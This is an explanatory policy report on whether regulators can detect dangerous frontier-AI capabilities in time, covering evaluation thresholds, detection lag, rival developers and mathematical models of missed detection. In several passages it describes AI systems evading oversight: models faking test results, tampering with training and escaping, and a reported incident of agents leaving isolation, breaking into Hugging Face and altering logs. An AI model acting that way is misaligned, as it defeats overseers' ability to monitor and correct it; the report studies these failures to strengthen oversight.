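# Whether regulators can detect world-destroying AI capabilities in time when several developers are close to them

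## What regulators would have to detect, and the ways they can

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI programs of their day. They learn from very large amounts of data, and their developers cannot predict exactly what a new one will be able to do. Some researchers fear that a future model could help someone kill a large part of humanity, or could escape human control with a similar result. Many plans for preventing this rely on governments to stop a model once it becomes too dangerous. Governments can do that only if they find out soon enough, and several developers may reach the same abilities within months of one another.

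Three public bodies do much of the official work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The third is the American testing centre, which has changed its name twice. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). This report calls it CAISI, the name on its assessments from the first half of 2026. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes it as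 a Commerce Department unit that helps test frontier systems before deployment. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers, so it is not strictly a regulator.

### World-destroying capabilities and their precursors

A world-destroying capability is one that could kill or permanently disempower most of humanity if the AI system that has it were misused or out of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes permanent disempowerment from extinction and from an irreversible collapse of civilisation. People might survive disempowerment, and even live well, but they would have permanently lost any real influence over where civilisation goes. "Out of control" has a fairly settled meaning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's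 control, with no clear path to regaining it.

This bar is far higher than the usual one in the testing literature. That literature goes back largely to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), in which Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued for testing general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities. They count a risk as extreme if the harm would be at least roughly tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could cause that much harm and still be far from able to end civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human populations live far apart and in very different conditions, so anyone arguing for extinction has to explain why survival and recovery would fail everywhere.

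Nobody can test for a world-destroying capability directly, because a model that succeeded at the test would cause the disaster. Even smaller tests carry some danger. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread to other computers could let it spread. The capability also depends partly on things outside the model. Bengio and colleagues list the importance of the systems it interacts with, the channels through which it can act and the permissions it holds. For example, a model with access to cloud computing accounts has options that the same model lacks in a customer-service chat window.

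Regulators watch for precursor capabilities, which are lesser, testable abilities that they take as signs that a world-destroying one is near. They use structured tests of what a system can do, called evaluations, and compare the results with a threshold, a stated level of capability at which stronger precautions or restrictions should begin.

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine abilities worth testing:

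- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it)
- self-proliferation

They expected the worst scenarios to combine several of these. They also proposed, as a rule of thumb, that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its makers never intended. Later lists overlap heavily with theirs. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda drafted around a conference of more than 100 participants, lists cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, manipulation, AI research and autonomy. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that campaigns for "red lines"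 single out self-replication, deception, power-seeking, cyberattacks and help with weapons.

Four of these precursors matter most for the question of timing.

The most direct world-destroying capability is helping people build biological weapons, since a pathogen spreads by itself once a small group has released it. Testers can check for it with what Song and colleagues call an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who do not. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. The developers had not shown that the models would do so.

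Cyberattack capability includes finding flaws in software, exploiting them and staying hidden afterwards. It threatens infrastructure, and a model could also use it to escape the computers it runs on. The US government finalized the details of voluntary tests for hacking ability in August 2026, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026).

Autonomous operation means that an AI system carries out long tasks without human help, at the extreme earning money, renting computers and running more copies of itself. Researchers often express part of this ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. Autonomy alone proves little about how dangerous a system is, since the system might spread widely and still be incapable of large-scale harm.

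Automated AI research looks the least alarming of the capabilities regulators would have to detect, because a model that designs experiments and improves training methods harms no one by doing so. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the page that sets out the American centre's mandate, directs its evaluations at "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave room for autonomous operation and automated AI research, but the page names neither, even though on one influential line of reasoning automated research is the precursor that should raise the alarm first.

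### Why the line may come early

That reasoning comes from Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and starts from a proposed international ban on very large training runs. A system counts as "catastrophically dangerous" in this paper if it meets any one of four conditions:

- it can cause catastrophic harm directly
- it can substantially help to develop a system that can
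- someone could modify it to cause such harm
- someone could modify it to help develop such a system

Under Barnett's definition, a model that can do the work of an AI research team already crosses the danger threshold, even if it cannot design a pathogen or break into a power grid and most people would call it safe. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but the finished model can run on only a few. Whoever holds it can use it to develop better training methods, and each improvement reduces the computing needed to train a more dangerous successor. Barnett cites estimates that past progress in methods has cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. At those rates, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would, a year from now, take between about 1,700 and 33,000 chips running for the same length of time.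 A government that watches only the largest data centres could miss such a run.

Ordinary training leaves copies of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, on many chips. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore wants governments to act even earlier, before anyone trains such a system.

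A regulator who accepts this has to judge a model before it exists, using evidence from weaker ones. Shevlane and colleagues had already recommended a similar approach of testing earlier models, forecasting what the planned training run will produce, and then testing again at intervals during the run. The regulator also needs a warning margin, with the alarm set far enough below the threshold to leave time to act before a developer crosses it.

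Where the line falls depends on what "substantially" means. Any competent coding model gives AI researchers some help, and Barnett doesn't specify how much is too much. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous development by itself. Depending on how strictly the word is read, models might have crossed the line already or might not cross it for some years. A model that helps directly with work on a pathogen could also arrive before one that can replace a research team, in which case the biological tests would matter most.

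### Three routes to detection

A regulator can learn of a capability when the developer reports it, when the regulator's own staff test the model, or when outsiders infer it from physical and other traces.

Reporting gives regulators access to what developers know about their own models. Shevlane and colleagues see no substitute for a developer's own evaluations, since its researchers understand the design and have deeper access than an outsider gets through an online interface. But someone has to report the results to the authorities. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated government body, from information sharing, the continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A company can share a good deal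 of information without any official learning that a particular model has passed a particular threshold. It may also keep what it knows to itself for commercial reasons. Employees can go to the authorities without the company's consent, and Barnett would give those who do so legal protection.

Regulators can remove some of that dependence by testing models themselves, but only models they can access. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes agreements under which CAISI evaluates models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after deployment. The work includes elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with prompting, tools, further training or more computing time. Without elicitation, a test may understate what a model can do, and even good tests cannot yet rule an ability out. The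 hardest models to access are internal ones, which a company uses in-house before releasing them or without ever doing so. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues suggested that highly capable models might need evaluation before a company's own AI researchers started using them as coding assistants. Whether a regulator can require this depends on its legal powers.

Regulators can infer some of what a developer is doing without its cooperation. Barnett mentions satellite images, power infrastructure and supply-chain paperwork, and adds that few people can advance the frontier of AI, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of open-source intelligence for spotting AI that has escaped control, finds that such methods can provide meaningful early warning if investigators work with people who understand AI. However, this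 kind of evidence mostly shows that a project exists and how large it is, and satellite images of a data centre don't show what the model inside can do.

A compute threshold is a legal or proposed trigger based on the size of a training run, measured in operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says that finding hidden computing capacity is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the threshold falls, because existing methods work poorly on small facilities.

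### Where the time goes

Between a model gaining an ability and a restriction taking hold there are six steps.

| Step | What happens | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | The model acquires the ability, in training or later through better tools or prompts | Detection lag (starts) |
| Test | Someone runs an evaluation that could reveal it | Detection lag |
| Recognition | The testers understand what the result means | Detection lag |
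| Report | The finding reaches the regulator | Detection lag (ends) |
| Decision | The regulator checks the finding and chooses what to do | Response time |
| Restriction | An effective measure comes into force | Response time (ends) |

Detection lag is the time between a system gaining a capability and a regulator learning of it. Response time runs from then until an effective restriction is in force. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) similarly divides incident handling into detection, verification, response and recovery, following the standard cycle for computer security incidents. Verification falls partly in both periods, because a regulator with an unconfirmed report only partly knows of the capability. The table counts verification under decision.

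An AI model's capabilities can take longer to recognize than anyone plans for. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had been in use for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step improved its performance significantly. Governments deciding when to act also face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

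The restriction arrives before the threshold only if L + R < W, where L is the detection lag for the alarm level, R is the response time, and W is the time a developer needs to cross the warning margin. In a hypothetical case where detection and response each take 12 weeks and the developer crosses the margin in 16, the restriction comes 8 weeks late. The margin is a distance in capability, so faster progress shortens W even if the alarm level stays the same.

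Detection in this sense differs from forecasting, which concerns models that do not exist yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a capability's demonstration, deployment and effects on society may follow different timelines, and suggests basing safety policy mainly on demonstrated capabilities. Regulators can use a forecast to decide when to start looking, but not to identify which model to restrict. Detection also does not require public disclosure, since a company can inform a regulator in confidence. There are reasons to keep results confidential. Shevlane and colleagues worry that sharing them could lead rivals to rush their own releases or encourage new weapons programmes.

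### Who the developers are

The developers in question include American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, most of which a regulator can at least contact. They also include Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, whose work American and European officials can't examine until the companies publish something. CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after its release, which NIST dates to 16 June 2026.

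GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and modify its parameters. Nobody can recall such a model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model that stays on its developer's servers. The parts of Barnett's definition about modification matter most for open-weight models, because the people who make one dangerous may have no connection to the company that built it.

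The remaining possibility is a state project, which a government might run inside a military data centre. Even a government with no such project would find it hard to prove that to a rival without opening sites it wants to keep closed.

Each of these developers has its own detection lag, perhaps a few weeks for a company that cooperates and far longer for a hidden programme. The follower gap is the time between the first developer reaching a capability and the next one reaching it. During that gap, a regulator has only one developer to deal with.

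## The argument that detection fails when several developers are close

If the follower gap is only a few months, rivals may have the same dangerous ability before the regulator has finished with the first company. Some researchers conclude that governments cannot afford to wait until they detect a dangerous system. The case for this rests on four premises:

1. Several developers will reach the danger level within a short time of one another.
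2. Detecting a dangerous model and restricting it takes longer than that.
3. The signs of danger are weakest, or people trust them least, close to the threshold.
4. A single miss can be irreversible.

If all four are true, a government that waits for detection will act too late.

Different people have argued for different parts of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute where Barnett works, argues that rivals will follow the leader closely and that nobody will get to learn from the first really serious mistake. Barnett argues that the threshold will not be visible in advance. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the AI systems most likely to speed up AI development will first be used inside companies, where outsiders can't see them. The main critic is Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what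 people intend. He rejects Yudkowsky's prediction of sudden jumps in ability but accepts much of the rest.

### How closely rivals will follow

In MIRI's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky predicts that two years after one developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) His reasons are that the necessary chips are widely available and that researchers keep improving their methods and publishing them. He thinks that if every powerful developer held back, this would only delay the outcome, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. In a 2021 discussion, he had estimated a wait of three months to two years before somebody else builds a lethal system.

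Yudkowsky doesn't derive these figures from data. Three months may be too short for a regulator to finish one investigation, while two years would be enough for several and perhaps for a new law.

Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, says that large organisations make most of the progress at the frontier, but that smaller teams are close behind and reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources. This is a reason to expect short gaps between developers. Bergal worries that a very large number of people will be able to build a dangerous AGI before anyone can build a safe one. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four months.

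This could change if the leader pulls away. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for an acceleration in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so that years of progress take months or less. Once AI systems do all the research, the outcome depends on r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the automated workforce then grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and fades if r is below 1. The paper cites central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. A four-month lead would then equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

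Chan and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Experiments may need more computing power as models grow, which could rule out an explosion driven by software alone. A large training run can also take three months or more, however quickly AI systems come up with ideas.

A leader that far ahead would leave the regulator with only one developer to worry about for a while. That would not help much, because a warning margin that would take a year to cross today would then take five weeks.

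### Whether regulators can keep up

In the earlier example, the leader crosses the threshold in week 16 and the restriction takes effect in week 24. The restriction may still stop the other developers if it covers them too. A follower ten weeks behind the leader would cross the threshold in week 26, so the restriction would take effect two weeks before then. A follower four weeks behind would cross in week 20, before the restriction takes effect. In general, a restriction on every developer stops the follower if L + R < W + G, where G is the follower gap.

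When developers are close together, a regulator loses the extra time it would have had to stop the leader's rivals, though their closeness does not by itself make the regulator miss the leader. The problem is worse if the restriction applies to only one company or model, because the regulator then has to start again with each rival.

The follower's L and R should also be smaller than the leader's. Once one model has shown a dangerous ability, testers know what to look for in the others and which prompts or tools bring it out. Officials who have drafted one order can copy it. This is the best reply to the claim that regulators are too slow, and it holds whenever the regulator learns what the leader has built.

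Chan and colleagues doubt that regulators will learn this. Chan's co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of modern AI research, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They write that systems able to automate AI research are "first used internally" and that much automation could happen "without external visibility". Current reporting rules either do not properly cover a company's use of AI in its own research or do not specify which indicators it must report.

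Some companies publish figures anyway. Anthropic has reported that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March 2026. A regulator could learn a lot from a change that fast, but only if Anthropic chooses to publish the figures. Chan and colleagues find the voluntary figures incomplete and uneven across companies.

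Proponents of this argument also expect governments that start setting up safeguards after the capability has arrived to be too late, because legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up. This is more an argument against starting late than against detection, because a government with its powers and procedures ready could respond much faster than one that has to pass a law first.

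Yudkowsky does not expect governments to solve the problem. In *AGI Ruin* he argues that whoever builds AGI first must use it for some act powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. His deliberately exaggerated example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls this idea misguided because a company with that much power could dictate terms to everyone, and existing states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks restricting powerful computers by ordinary political means would be an unusual success by historical standards, but much more likely than Yudkowsky's overall odds of survival imply. He still sees a good chance that the world would respond unproductively even if everyone agreed about the danger, and says COVID lowered his expectations.

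### Warning signs near the threshold

Yudkowsky argues that some dangers will stay hidden until a system is already too capable. A weak system never has a real opportunity to overpower its operators, so nobody can observe what it would do with one. A stronger system might behave well because it understands that people are checking.

Barnett reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that there are no clear "points of no return" on the way to losing control of AI development. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, for example, and governments may only find out afterwards that they have passed such a point.

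There is some evidence that measurements get less reliable for the most capable models. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* (Bello, 2026) reports that in May 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons, estimated a time horizon of about 17 hours at a 50% success rate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. It can fix this by adding longer tasks, but the next gap will probably also appear at the frontier, because testers have had the least time to prepare for the newest models.

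Testers can also disagree about the same model. Bello recalls that researchers at Fudan University in China reported in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it. A regulator with both reports would have to work out whether one team had made a mistake or the two had defined the red line differently.

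Besides measuring capabilities, regulators have to judge whether they can trust developers' accounts of them. Anthropic's original threshold for chemical and biological weapons was a model that could "significantly help" certain groups to create and deploy them. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that its new model met this wording, read very literally, but said the model did not reach the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. It rewrote the threshold in May. Anthropic may well have been right that the wording was poor, but an outside official could not easily have told whether the company was correcting a bad threshold or explaining away a warning.

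### Whether gradual progress gives warning

Christiano disagrees most strongly with Yudkowsky about how suddenly dangerous abilities will appear. He expects AI systems to get better at improving themselves gradually, much as human researchers improve them, with no single threshold at which everything changes. He also doubts that a system could hide its abilities for long, because developers train systems to do impressive things and training weeds out those that don't. He therefore expects that by the time a system can design something catastrophic, earlier systems will have done something slightly less impressive.

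If Christiano is right that AI progress will be gradual, regulators will get many weaker versions of each dangerous ability to study. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that the slower the change someone expects, the more they should work on steering governments and companies, and the less on getting every technical detail right beforehand. In the essay's account, Yudkowsky replies that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know which measurement to graph, without looking gradual at the time.

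So far the record favours Christiano on this point. *AGI Ruin* predicts sharp gains in capability at some stage. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, written when GPT-5.4 was a current model, finds that none had occurred, although companies were already using AI heavily in their own research. Chan and colleagues, writing in September, still describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady.

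But steady progress in ability can still produce a sudden change in danger. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* compares the risk to a function that is zero when x is negative and equal to x after that, where x is the system's capability relative to the point at which it becomes dangerous. If x starts at −50 and rises by one a month, the risk is zero for fifty months, and safety methods seem to work perfectly. Then the risk starts to climb, although x is still rising at the same rate. In the commenter's story, one model passes its tests and the next, only slightly more capable, fakes its results until the company puts it to work internally, then tampers with later training runs and escapes.

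In this example, a regulator who waited for harm would get no warning, while one who measured x directly would get fifty months of it if someone knew where zero was. Barnett says nobody knows that. Gradual progress therefore mainly helps governments that track precursor capabilities and set the threshold for action well below their best guess at the danger level.

Christiano concedes part of this. He thinks that catastrophically risky systems could exist soon and that there probably won't be a strong consensus about the danger until they pose a meaningful risk every year. He says there may be no "fire alarm". He also sees a real chance that AI will go from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognisable within months, although he thinks years are likelier. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that Christiano had come to put the chance of a slow transition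 at only 40%, where "slow" means that the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over a one-year period. This report is second-hand, but it suggests that the leading advocate of gradual change no longer confidently expects it.

### When a miss is permanent

Yudkowsky thinks a missed detection could be final because people can't learn from a failure that kills everyone. People normally solve hard problems by trying things and learning from what goes wrong, and they can do that with weak AI systems. Christiano agrees that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but he disagrees that earlier experiments teach little. He points out that researchers can study deception, for example, in systems too weak to do much damage with it.

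Barnett gives a less dramatic reason, which is that it is hard to prove a developer has deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Even tamper-proof records of the training run would not prove it, because someone might have copied the weights by measuring physical traces from the chips, such as their power use, and this would be easier for the developer than for any outsider. A government that discovers such a model would have to monitor what the developer runs from then on and watch for copies leaving the building, though one might already have left. If the weights have reached only a small group, the authorities might still stop them from spreading further, but Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse either the development or the release of such a model.

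This shows that a miss can make AI permanently much harder to control, but not that every miss leads to disaster. The definition Barnett uses includes models that are dangerous only because they could help build something worse, and a government that finds such a model late may still be able to prevent that worse thing from being built.

One failure in 2026 was clearly recoverable. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. People found out and dealt with it. More capable agents might have kept running on computers that OpenAI did not control.

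The further a missed system is past the threshold, the more likely the first miss is to be fatal. Christiano argues that before any system can overpower humanity, other powerful systems will either have killed people in more ordinary ways or have greatly advanced human research. On that view, the first miss will probably fall short of the worst case. But he also thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity to resist, so he doesn't expect people to get a second try every time.

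### Rivals as watchdogs, and the number of projects

Having several developers close together can also help detection. A company a few months behind the leader employs people who understand the leader's work and would like to see the leader held back. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that competition gives companies a reason to scrutinise each other's systems. If there were only one project, fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. Staff are another source of information for regulators. Bergal doubts that large AI organisations can keep their software secret from motivated, well-resourced outsiders, and the leaks that help rivals catch up could also tip off a regulator.

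A regulator could not safely rely on rivals to report each other. A developer can test a rival's product once it is on sale, but can learn about an internal model only through gossip or espionage. And a company that hears about a breakthrough elsewhere may try to catch up instead of telling the authorities.

If having many close rivals is the problem, governments could merge them. Forethought, a research organisation, examines what would happen if all Western AGI development took place in one project. Western companies would no longer race each other, although teams inside the project might. Regulation could also reduce the racing without a merger. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict, because pooling the West's chips could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause, but could also prompt China to centralise its own work and try harder to steal the American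 model. A single project could have better security but would attract more serious attacks.

The main objection to centralising AI development in one project is political. The project would hold far more power than any company does now, and Forethought expects it to work very closely with the US government. Forethought's best guess, which it describes as very uncertain, is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would make a coup or a permanent dictatorship more likely.

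The case that a merger would help detection looks fairly strong at first. Inspectors would have only one organisation to visit, with no Western follower a few months behind. Each additional project is also another chance for someone to build a dangerous system, even if nobody is racing. But Forethought expects a merged project to have close ties with government, so officials would be inspecting their own government's most important programme, with no competitor to point out what they had missed. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the more extreme possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice, which no regulator could restrict. Forethought has since compared other arrangements, including projects led by the UN or by a coalition of countries. A coalition might let several governments watch the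 same project, although they would first have to agree on who runs it.

### Whether one miss leads to another

Much of the disagreement is about how a miss at one developer affects the chance of a miss at another. If misses are independent, each has its own cause. For example, one company might forget to file a report, while a tester at another chooses the wrong prompts. Every extra developer then adds another chance of disaster, and with enough developers even a good detection system will eventually fail.

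Tests can also miss dangerous capabilities in several models for the same reason. METR's trouble with tasks above 16 hours would affect any model of that ability, whoever built it. The models may also share flaws. *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, argues that if the first advanced system has the aims its makers intended, later ones very probably will too, and if it doesn't, they probably won't. If the first system fools a test, the later ones might therefore fool it too. In this case, adding developers does little to raise the chance of a miss, but a miss would apply to every developer's model at once, and no rival would be in a position to notice.

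One reply to *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* is that although sudden jumps in ability would mean fewer warnings, similarity between systems doesn't make such jumps more likely. If progress is gradual, a flaw shared by every developer's models should appear in weaker models first. Testing by separate teams with different methods would also help. Fudan and Shanghai AI Laboratory reached opposite conclusions about the same models, which was confusing but showed that something needed checking.

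Regulators are best placed if the first failure to detect a dangerous capability comes to light and people fix the cause before the next developer reaches that capability. There is some evidence that this could happen. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic published a report on three real-world incidents in its cybersecurity tests. In August, AISI reported unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during cyber testing. The reports that Chan and colleagues list don't establish that one disclosure prompted another, but they show that several organisations looked into similar failures within weeks.

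That kind of correction works only if the first failure is visible and survivable, and if the fix is in place before the next developer reaches the same capability. A four-month gap is probably long enough for a regulator with access to rivals' models to repair a faulty test and run it again on them, but probably too short to pass a law granting that access.

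## Mathematical models of late and missed detection

A regulator's chance of fixing its tests between one developer's breakthrough and the next depends on how often the tests miss a dangerous AI system and how late they catch one. Nobody has measured either figure for a world-destroying capability, but several researchers have built mathematical models of the problem. Most of the numbers in these models are illustrative, so the models can't predict when a regulator will fail, but they help show which assumptions matter most.

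### How tests miss a dangerous model

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) places every AI system on a single scale of danger. A system's true level rises as its developer improves it, but testers can't see that level directly. Their estimate, written ŷ, is the highest level any test confirms. If tests confirm levels 2, 3 and 4.5, the estimate is 4.5, even if the true level is 7. Tests in this model never confirm a level the system has not reached, so the estimate can be too low but not too high.

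How far it falls short depends on the test sensitivity, r(y), which is the rate at which a set of tests picks up danger at level y. To see how, divide the range between some level ŷ and the true level into very thin slices. In a slice of width du at level u, the tests have a chance of about r(u)du of confirming the danger. The estimate stays at or below ŷ only if the tests fail in every slice above it. Multiplying all those chances of failure together gives

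F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du),

where the integral runs from ŷ up to the true level. F(ŷ) is the probability that the estimate is no higher than ŷ. With the danger threshold in place of ŷ, it is the probability that testers have not noticed a system crossing that threshold.

In the paper's main example, danger is measured from 0 to 10 and rises by one level per time step, and the threshold is 5. Bova and colleagues compare strong tests with weak ones, and constant sensitivities of 2 for the strong tests and 0.5 for the weak ones reproduce their results. Tests with a constant sensitivity k underestimate danger by about 1/k levels on average. The shortfall is half a level for the strong tests and two levels for the weak ones, so the weak tests would typically place a system at level 7 close to the threshold.

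Among the systems that testers catch, the strong tests detect the crossing half a step late on average, and the weak tests about one and a half steps late. The weak tests miss the crossing with probability exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%. In a miss, the system reaches the top of the scale without any test confirming that it passed 5.

Bova and colleagues then suppose the testers lacked the resources to build good tests for the highest levels, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6.

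| Test sensitivity | Average lag, if caught | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 0.5 steps | Below 0.01% |
| 0.5 throughout | 1.5 steps | 8% |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | Just under 0.5 steps | 9% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 1.3 steps | 41% |

With the weak tests, the miss rate rises fivefold while the average lag gets slightly shorter, because the testers catch most systems either soon after the crossing or not at all. A regulator who judged the tests by how quickly past alarms came would think the tests were improving.

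Concentrating tests on the highest levels causes a different problem. If sensitivity is 0.1 below level 6 and 2 above it, testers eventually catch nearly every system, but about a step later than with strong tests at every level. Until then, they have almost no idea how close the danger is. When the true level is 5, their estimate averages about 1. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a limited budget between tests for the dangers just ahead of current systems and tests for more severe ones. They also warn against starting late, because testers then have less time to build the tests and less information about how fast danger is rising.

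### What competition does to the tests

The drop in sensitivity at high levels could come from competition. In a second simulation by Bova and colleagues, developers spend heavily on new tests at first, then cut back as their systems become more capable and the rewards for releasing first grow. The early spending pays for tests somewhat ahead of current systems, so the estimates become more accurate for a while. Officials would see a good record until the systems overtake those tests. Sensitivity then falls sharply, the estimates develop a large error just past the danger threshold, and the testers have very little chance of noticing that a system has crossed it.

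Bova and colleagues take the assumption that spending falls from earlier models of technology races. Their simulation shows what would happen if spending fell, but not that real companies will behave this way. A government that paid for its own tests could keep up the spending, although it would still need access to the systems.

Competition can also cause harm that money for tests would not fix. If companies scale up to much larger systems in fewer steps, testers see fewer intermediate systems and learn less about how danger grows with general ability. Staff facing a tight deadline may also dismiss a true warning as a false alarm and spend their remaining time justifying the dismissal. The detection lag would then be short, but the company would still treat the system as safe.

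### Several developers at once

The following figures are this report's own illustration of what happens when several developers cross the threshold. They use miss rates from an example by Bova and colleagues, who do not calculate this case.

If misses are independent, the chance of detecting all n developers that cross the threshold is (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the miss rate. With five developers, a regulator that misses 8% of crossings has about a 65% chance of detecting all of them. At a miss rate of 41%, the chance is about 7%.

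These odds change when a single flaw can cause several misses. The next table keeps the miss rate for each developer at 41% and changes only how much of that rate comes from a shared flaw. In the middle row, there is a 20% chance that one flaw hides all five systems, and any other misses are independent.

| How misses are related | Chance of catching all five | Chance of catching none |
|---|---|---|
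| Independent | 7% | 1% |
| Partly shared | 18% | 20% |
| Wholly shared | 59% | 41% |

Which of these is worst depends on how much damage a single miss does. If one undetected system is enough for disaster, the regulator needs to catch all five, and its odds are by far the best when misses are wholly shared. If the regulator can recover from a miss as long as it catches at least one of the five, independent misses are much safer.

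The evidence on shared errors is indirect because it concerns ordinary test questions, not dangerous capabilities. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models make correlated mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This matters most for regulators who use one AI model to check another, because two checkers that agree may both be wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that choosing checkers from different model families makes their errors less correlated but does not remove their shared blind spot.

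Learning from the first system caught can change the odds even more. Suppose that the developers cross the threshold one after another, that misses are independent, and that catching one system lets the regulator repair its tests so that they catch every later one. At a miss rate of 41%, the chance of catching all five systems rises from 7% to 59%, because the regulator only needs to catch the first one with the unrepaired tests. If it can also run the repaired tests on systems it has already cleared, it fails only when it misses all five, which happens about 1% of the time. However, it would catch some of them late.

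Repairing the tests takes time. If two more developers cross the threshold before the repaired tests are ready, the regulator has to catch the first three with the old tests, and the chance of catching all five as they cross falls to 21%. If the old tests miss either every developer or none, there is a 41% chance that the regulator never gets a first case to learn from.

### Whether the restriction comes in time

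A regulator who detects a dangerous system still needs time to respond. As before, the regulator can stop the first developer only if detection and response together take less time than the warning margin (L + R < W). A regulator who sets the alarm at the danger threshold itself has no margin and can't stop the first developer in advance, because in the Bova model nobody can detect a crossing before it happens. The regulator can then stop the next developer only if L + R is less than the follower gap, G.

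Some developers already build a safety margin into their testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy with "alert thresholds", which flag that a model may reach a critical level before its next assessment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes tests that give a developer time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

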